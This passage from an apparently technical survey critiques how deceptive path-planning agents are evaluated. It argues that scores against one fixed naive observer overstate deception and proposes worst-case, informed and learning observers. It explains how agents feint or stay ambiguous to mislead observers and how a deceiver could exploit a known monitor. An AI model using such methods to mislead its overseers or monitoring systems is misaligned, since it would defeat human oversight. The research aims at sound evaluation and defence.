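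Even a shared path that adds no distance has a drawback, because it leaves the observer unsure instead of wrong. On the two-goal grid, exaggeration reduced the naive observer's average probability for the true goal to 0.24. If an observer knows the method and the two goals are equally likely, its probability for the true goal, averaged over many trips, can't fall below one half, whatever the method. This is because Bayes' rule with the right model never makes beliefs less accurate on average. With n equally likely goals, the minimum is 1/n. A shared path keeps the observer at that minimum until the routes split.

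The earlier feint game, in which the observer guesses after three steps, gives an idea of how much the deceiver loses when it can no longer create a false belief. Suppose a correct guess is as bad for the deceiver as c extra steps. Walking up the middle then averages 9 + c/2 steps, whatever the observer does. The randomised feint averages 12 + c/2, which is three steps more. A plain feint comes to 15 steps if the observer trusts it and 15 + c if the observer doesn't.

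When c is 12, the middle path costs 15, the same as a feint that fools a trusting observer, but it doesn't require the observer to be trusting. When c is 24, the middle path costs 21, six steps more than a successful feint, while a failed feint costs 39. Hiding is therefore worse than feinting only when the stakes are high and the observer is likely to believe the feint.

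## What does a test against one fixed observer measure?

The value of a feint depends on who is watching, so a published deception score means little without a description of the observer used to produce it. Most scores come from a single observer that interprets every path the same way throughout the test.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, studied agents that hide their reward function, the rule that sets how much each outcome is worth to them. Their ambiguity model, AM, is one of the planners that later failed to deceive Cao and colleagues' learning recognizer. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that AM works badly when the agent has to learn how its surroundings behave, and built DEAM to fix this. Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Sampling-Based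 Motion Planning*, added a reward for deception to RRT*, a planner that grows a tree of random paths and keeps shortening them. Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, extended deceptive planning from maps to tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages.

The table compares these tests with three from earlier sections. An observer counts as adapting if it changes how it interprets paths after learning where earlier ones led.

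| Test | What the observer knows | Does it adapt? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The candidate reward functions; expects efficient behaviour | No | Probability of the true reward function; reward earned |
| Savas and colleagues | People who see the map, the goals and part of one path | No, one clip each | Guesses and confidence |
| Nichols and colleagues | A neural network trained on near-shortest paths | No | Share of correct guesses; races against a pirate |
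| Lewis and Miller | The map and goals; expects efficient movement | No | Probability of the true goal; path cost; captures by a pirate |
| Price and colleagues | Two recognizers that know the task and the goals | No | Share of the plan in which the true goal is not ranked first; a score that uses no observer |
| *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* | Expects near-shortest paths; can block one of several places | No | Length of the whole trip, including the way round the block |
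| Fang and colleagues | No observer takes part | – | Direction of travel; match with the route of Savas and colleagues' planner |

Several of these papers acknowledge the limitation. Nichols and colleagues call their observer naive, and Lewis and Miller list the naive observer among their study's weaknesses.

### Planning and testing with the same model

J(σ, o) is the deceiver's cost when it uses strategy σ against observer o, averaged over its possible goals and any random choices. A planner built around one observer, o₀, searches for the σ that minimizes J(σ, o₀). If researchers then report J(σ, o₀), they are reporting the quantity that the planner minimized. A low value shows that the search worked, but not that the strategy would deceive an observer who reasons differently from o₀, because the calculation included no such observer.

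Masters and Sardina's fourth strategy avoided every place that their recognizer treats as truthful, so that recognizer was bound to find its paths deceptive. The informative results were the path lengths and computing times.

Nichols and colleagues tested their planner against a different network from the one it consulted. The two networks had the same design, but each was trained on its own set of 40,000 near-shortest paths to five goals. The test network identified the goal correctly 46 per cent of the time on ordinary RRT* paths but only 10 per cent on the best deceptive ones, which were within 16 per cent of the optimal length. So the deception also works on a second network trained on the same kind of non-deceptive paths.

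But both networks assume honesty, and the 10 per cent success rate depends heavily on that assumption. If the five goals are equally common, an observer who knew that the network failed on these paths could double the network's success rate, to 20 per cent, by ignoring the path and guessing at random. Ruling out the goal the network ranks highest and guessing among the other four would do slightly better, at 22.5 per cent. A third network, trained on deceptive paths labelled with their true goals, might do far better, and the researchers already had the tools to build one.

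The planners in Lewis and Miller's study use a slightly different model from the test. The planners compare learned estimates of future reward, while the test uses the cost-difference rule, but both models assume efficient behavior. Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguity is more resilient because no recognition system can distinguish between two goals from a step that moves equally towards both.

That may be true of the step, but not of the planner. Before AM or DEAM looks for the most ambiguous step, it discards steps that make too little progress towards the real goal. The search for ambiguity treats all the goals alike, but the discarding rule depends on the real one. An informed observer who sees a step that the rule would have discarded for goal A can therefore eliminate A. DEAM can't easily do without the rule, since it reached its goal reliably only when the rule was strict.

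A planner can also fit a path closely to one observer's parameters. On a map with two goals, Savas and colleagues changed only how much efficiency the observer expects. When the observer expects almost perfect efficiency, the best exaggerated path just avoids the squares that an efficient traveller to the true goal might cross, but it swings towards the decoy when the observer tolerates more inefficiency. They assume that the deceiver knows this parameter and leave the effect of getting it wrong to future work. Their tests on people avoid the circularity, because the planner's model played no part in the participants' answers.

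### Two recognizers, and a score with none

Price and colleagues also avoid it, because their planners never consult the recognizers used in the test. One recognizer, Mirroring, works from a model of the task. The other also looks for landmarks, which every plan for a goal must achieve, such as picking up a certain key. The table shows some results for grid problems with three goals.

| Plan | Average cost | Mirroring doesn't rank the true goal first | Mirroring with landmarks doesn't | Observer-free score |
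|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan to the true goal | 6.8 | 72% | 31% | 0 |
| Head for the nearest false goal first | 14.0 | 92% | 83% | 0.50 |
| Head first for the false goal that shares most landmarks | 15.6 | 88% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Pass a point roughly midway between the true goal and one rival | 8.2 | 85% | 75% | 0.10 |

Which plan is most deceptive depends on the recognizer, though the differences at the top are small. The first row, which gives the results for an honest plan, matters more. Mirroring failed to rank the true goal first for 72 per cent of that plan, which is worse than picking one of three goals at random. Heading for a false goal first raises Mirroring's failure rate by 20 percentage points, to 92 per cent, but raises the other recognizer's by 52. Reporting "92 per cent deceptive" without the result for an honest agent would therefore be misleading.

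The measure in the last column is meant to work without an observer. Price and colleagues call a step deceptive if no optimal plan from the agent's current position to the true goal begins with it. They divide the share of such steps in the plan by the share of the plan's cost that is extra. On an open grid, every wasted step adds exactly two steps to the trip, the wasted step itself and one to make up for it. A path of length L with k wasted steps therefore scores (k/L) / (2k/L), which is always one half.

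On the two-goal grid, the full exaggeration through A scores 0.5, and so would a single pointless step to the side. The ambiguous walk up the middle scores 0 by design, because Price and colleagues regard an ambiguous step as truthful. Their averages for the grid problems are all multiples of 0.05, as expected if each of the ten plans scored either 0 or 0.5. This explains why, in the last row of the table, a short plan that misled both recognizers for most of its length scores only 0.10. On such grids the score measures little more than whether the plan took a detour.

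Fang and colleagues also score the path alone. They measure how much more the agent points towards the decoy than the true goal at each step, and average the result over the trip. All 500 of their exaggerated trips on one map leaned towards the decoy. This confirms that the planner exaggerates, but an informed observer could use the same lean to identify the true goal.

### What the observer does with its belief

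Many of these scores measure what the observer believes, not how it acts on those beliefs. In a second experiment by Lewis and Miller, a pirate heads for whichever goal its recognizer ranks first and tries to get there before the agent. On maps where the agents moved from square to square, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5 per cent of trials, DEAM in 54.0 per cent, and the version of AM that had to learn about its surroundings in 79.5 per cent.

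The belief scores did not predict this. AM kept the average probability of its true goal significantly below the honest agent's, and DEAM did no better on this measure. But AM's paths had 1.6 times the optimal cost, compared with 1.1 times for DEAM's, so the pirate had time to overtake AM.

DEAM sometimes lost races that an honest agent won from the same starting position. Some of its detours lowered the pirate's probability for the true goal without changing which goal the pirate ranked most likely. Others sent the pirate after a false goal that lay on the pirate's way to the real one. In a continuous environment, AM looked like the most deceptive agent near the end of its path, but only because it sometimes never reached its goal and so could keep the observer's probability for that goal low.

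In the races run by Nichols and colleagues, 52.8 per cent of the ordinary agents reached the goal before the pirate, compared with 75.4 per cent of agents that simulated a false goal and 74 per cent of agents that stayed ambiguous. The choice between the two styles of deception hardly affected the outcome.

*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* builds the observer's action into the planner. The observer places an obstacle where, given its beliefs, it expects to lengthen the trip most. Planners designed for a passive observer wasted steps on goals whose routes the observer could not obstruct. The new planners avoided this and tended to do best when the obstacle appeared during a critical window, which was steps 1 to 5 on one map and steps 19 to 30 on another. Outside the window, the results were mixed, and the older planners did better on the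 first map.

This observer is still naive about the path, and it doesn't choose when to intervene. The experiment compares the planners at each possible intervention time. A real opponent would choose both when and where to intervene, and one that knew the planner could choose the time when that planner does worst.

### The worst-case score

The worst-case score of a strategy is its cost against the observer that responds best to it:

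W(σ) = max J(σ, o), over all observers o in a stated set O

The definition has to include the set of observers, because an observer with more cameras or guards can do more damage. For the two-goal grid, let O contain every observer that watches the first three steps and then guesses. The table shows the scores calculated from the costs in the feint game, for two values of the penalty that a correct guess adds.

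| Strategy | Trusting observer, penalty 12 | Worst case, penalty 12 | Trusting observer, penalty 24 | Worst case, penalty 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 21 | 21 | 33 | 33 |
| Feint every time | 15 | 27 | 15 | 39 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 18 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
| Walk up the middle | 15 | 15 | 21 | 21 |

With a penalty of 24, the feint ranks first against the trusting observer and last in the worst case, while the other three strategies keep their order. With a penalty of 12, it ties for first against the trusting observer and still ranks last in the worst case. Someone who tested only against the trusting observer would conclude that feinting beats honesty by six steps, although it loses by six steps in the worst case.

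A test against one observer gives an optimistic bound whenever that observer belongs to O, because the maximum over a set can't be smaller than any one of its members:

J(σ, o₀) ≤ W(σ)

The bound does not give the size of the gap. In the table, the gap is zero for three strategies and 12 or 24 for the feint, which does best because the observer believes it. Planners that search for the lowest J(σ, o₀) tend to find strategies with large gaps, since the search does not penalize large gaps.

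The bound fails if the deceiver will never meet the tested observer. For example, if every observer on the grid distrusts the path, an honest deceiver has a cost of 9, although the test against a trusting observer gave 21.

### When a fixed observer is enough

Some deceivers do face a naive observer. A convoy that crosses a city once, watched by people who have no reason to be suspicious, is close to the situation in the single-clip studies, where exaggeration worked very well. A deceiver might also have a copy of the software that will monitor it and know that nobody will update the software before the trip. In either case, the right figure is J(σ, o₀) rather than the worst-case score.

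A fixed observer also lets researchers compare planners. Lewis and Miller found that AM performed badly without a model of its surroundings because it spent its training on the direct routes to each goal and learned little about the places a deceptive path visits. DEAM trains on deceptive paths instead, and because the observer stayed the same, they could attribute the shorter routes to the planner. Similarly, Fang and colleagues show that planning a few steps at a time can produce the same route as optimizing the whole path at once, at least on that map.

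The most serious defence of testing against a fixed observer is that best responses can be too hard to compute. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* says that it uses a simpler observer so that the problem can be solved efficiently. The paper also presents a conservative planner, which prepares for the worst possible obstacle at every step. That planner's computation grows as 2ᵏ, where k is the number of places the observer might block, so 20 places give more than a million combinations. The main planners' computation grows only in proportion to k.

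This is a good reason not to demand an equilibrium from every new planner, but a weaker reason not to test the planner against an informed observer. Finding an equilibrium means solving for the deceiver's and the observer's strategies at once. In a test, the deceiver's strategy is already fixed, so the tester only has to solve for the observer's. If the observer only has to guess the goal, the tester can run the planner many times for each goal, count how often each goal's trips pass through each place, and apply Bayes' rule to the counts.

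Fang and colleagues have done half of this work. Their heat maps show how often 500 trips to one goal visit each part of the map. Another 500 trips with the real and false goals swapped would give a second heat map. An informed observer could use the ratio between the two at any point to judge how strongly that position favours one goal over the other. An observer that also decides when and where to act is harder to compute, but that calculation still involves only one side's choices.

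### What a worst-case score hides

A worst-case score measures how well the deceiver does, so it can make a harmful trick look harmless. The feint misleads a trusting observer every time, even though its worst-case score of 27 suggests that no sensible deceiver would use it.

Suppose a share r of the observers on the grid distrust the path and the rest trust it. With a penalty of 12, a feint costs 15 + 12r on average and the straight route costs 21 − 12r, so the feint is better when fewer than a quarter of the observers are suspicious. If one observer in ten is suspicious, the feint costs 16.2, the straight route costs 19.8, and the feint leads nine out of ten observers to send their guards to the wrong place. Tests on untrained viewers are therefore the most relevant evidence for someone who wants to protect ordinary people from deceptive machines, and a deception's poor worst-case score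 does not show that those people are safe from it.

Planning for the worst case can also be a mistake for the deceiver, because the conservative planner takes a long, safe route even if the observer would never have placed an obstacle in its way.

### Testing the observer as well

The same problem affects claims that a recognizer can detect deception. Catching every trick designed for a naive observer doesn't show that the recognizer can catch a deceiver who anticipates how it works.

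On the grid with a penalty of 12, the distrusting observer catches every feint and the trusting one catches none, so by that test distrust is a much better policy. But the distrusting observer is easier to exploit, because a deceiver that knows it faces that observer can reduce its cost to 9 by going straight, whereas it can't get below 15 against the trusting observer.

The corresponding worst-case score for an observer is the lowest cost that any deceiver can achieve against it:

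V(o) = min J(σ, o), over all strategies σ in a stated set

To measure how hard an observer is to deceive, a tester has to freeze the observer and let a planner optimize against it. The method of Nichols and colleagues would suit this well, because their planner consults a neural network that stands in for the observer. If the tester retrained the observer on deceptive paths, the planner could consult a copy of the retrained network and search for new paths that mislead it. Only the observer's accuracy on those new paths would show whether retraining had made it hard to deceive or had just taught it to recognize the earlier kind of deception.

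A recognizer's accuracy on honest plans doesn't show how well it handles deceptive ones. In the grid problems of Price and colleagues, the recognizer failed to rank the true goal first for 72 per cent of an honest plan, and adding landmarks cut that share to 31 per cent. When the agent headed for a false goal first, adding landmarks cut the share only from 92 to 83 per cent. An observer also needs a test on honest travellers, because a test on deceptive plans alone would miss that the distrusting observer gets every honest traveller wrong.

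### What to report

A test of a deceptive planner could include four observers at moderate expense:

- A naive observer that expects efficient movement, with several values for how much efficiency it expects. Its model should differ from the one inside the planner.
- An informed observer that can run the planner for every candidate goal.
- A learning observer that sees where each trip ended and updates its recognizer. The true goal should change between trips.
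- A best-responding observer that knows the planner and chooses the most damaging action available, including when to take it.

The learning observer may try to infer more than a destination. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of wildlife patrols that must not reveal to poachers where the animals are. The observer in this study can use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent values from how it behaves. Lewis and Miller do not consider such observers because the method needs many examples of behaviour and their agents try to deceive over a single trip, but a patrol that goes out every day provides those examples.

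For each observer, the results should include the length of the agent's path relative to the shortest one, how often the agent reached its goal, what the observer believed and did, and how much the observer's action hurt the deceiver. As a baseline, an honest agent should face the same observers. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) likewise proposes measuring the degree of deception through beliefs, actions and utility together, and compares its measures with people's judgements of what is deceptive.

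A short report for the two-goal grid might look like this, with a penalty of 12 when the observer guesses correctly. The honest and middle routes take 9 steps each, and the exaggerated route takes 15. The simple learning observer counts where earlier agents went after the same first turn. It sees ten honest travellers turn left and go to A, then twenty exaggerating deceivers bound for B.

| Observer | Exaggerated route: belief in the true goal after three steps | Exaggerated route: total cost | Middle route: belief in the true goal after three steps | Middle route: total cost |
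|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, b = 1 | 0.0025 | 15 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Informed | 1 | 27 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Learning, average of twenty trips | 0 at first, 0.66 by the last trip | 20.7 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Best-responding | 1 | 27 | 0.5 | 15 |

The informed and best-responding observers get the same results here because both can only guess. Their results would differ on a map where they could place obstacles. The learning observer's result depends on the number of trips. The average cost of exaggeration is 20.7 over twenty trips and 25.7 over a hundred, so a report should plot the average against the number of trips.

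When the best response is too hard to compute, the largest loss any tested observer causes is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Testing another observer can raise that bound but never lower it.
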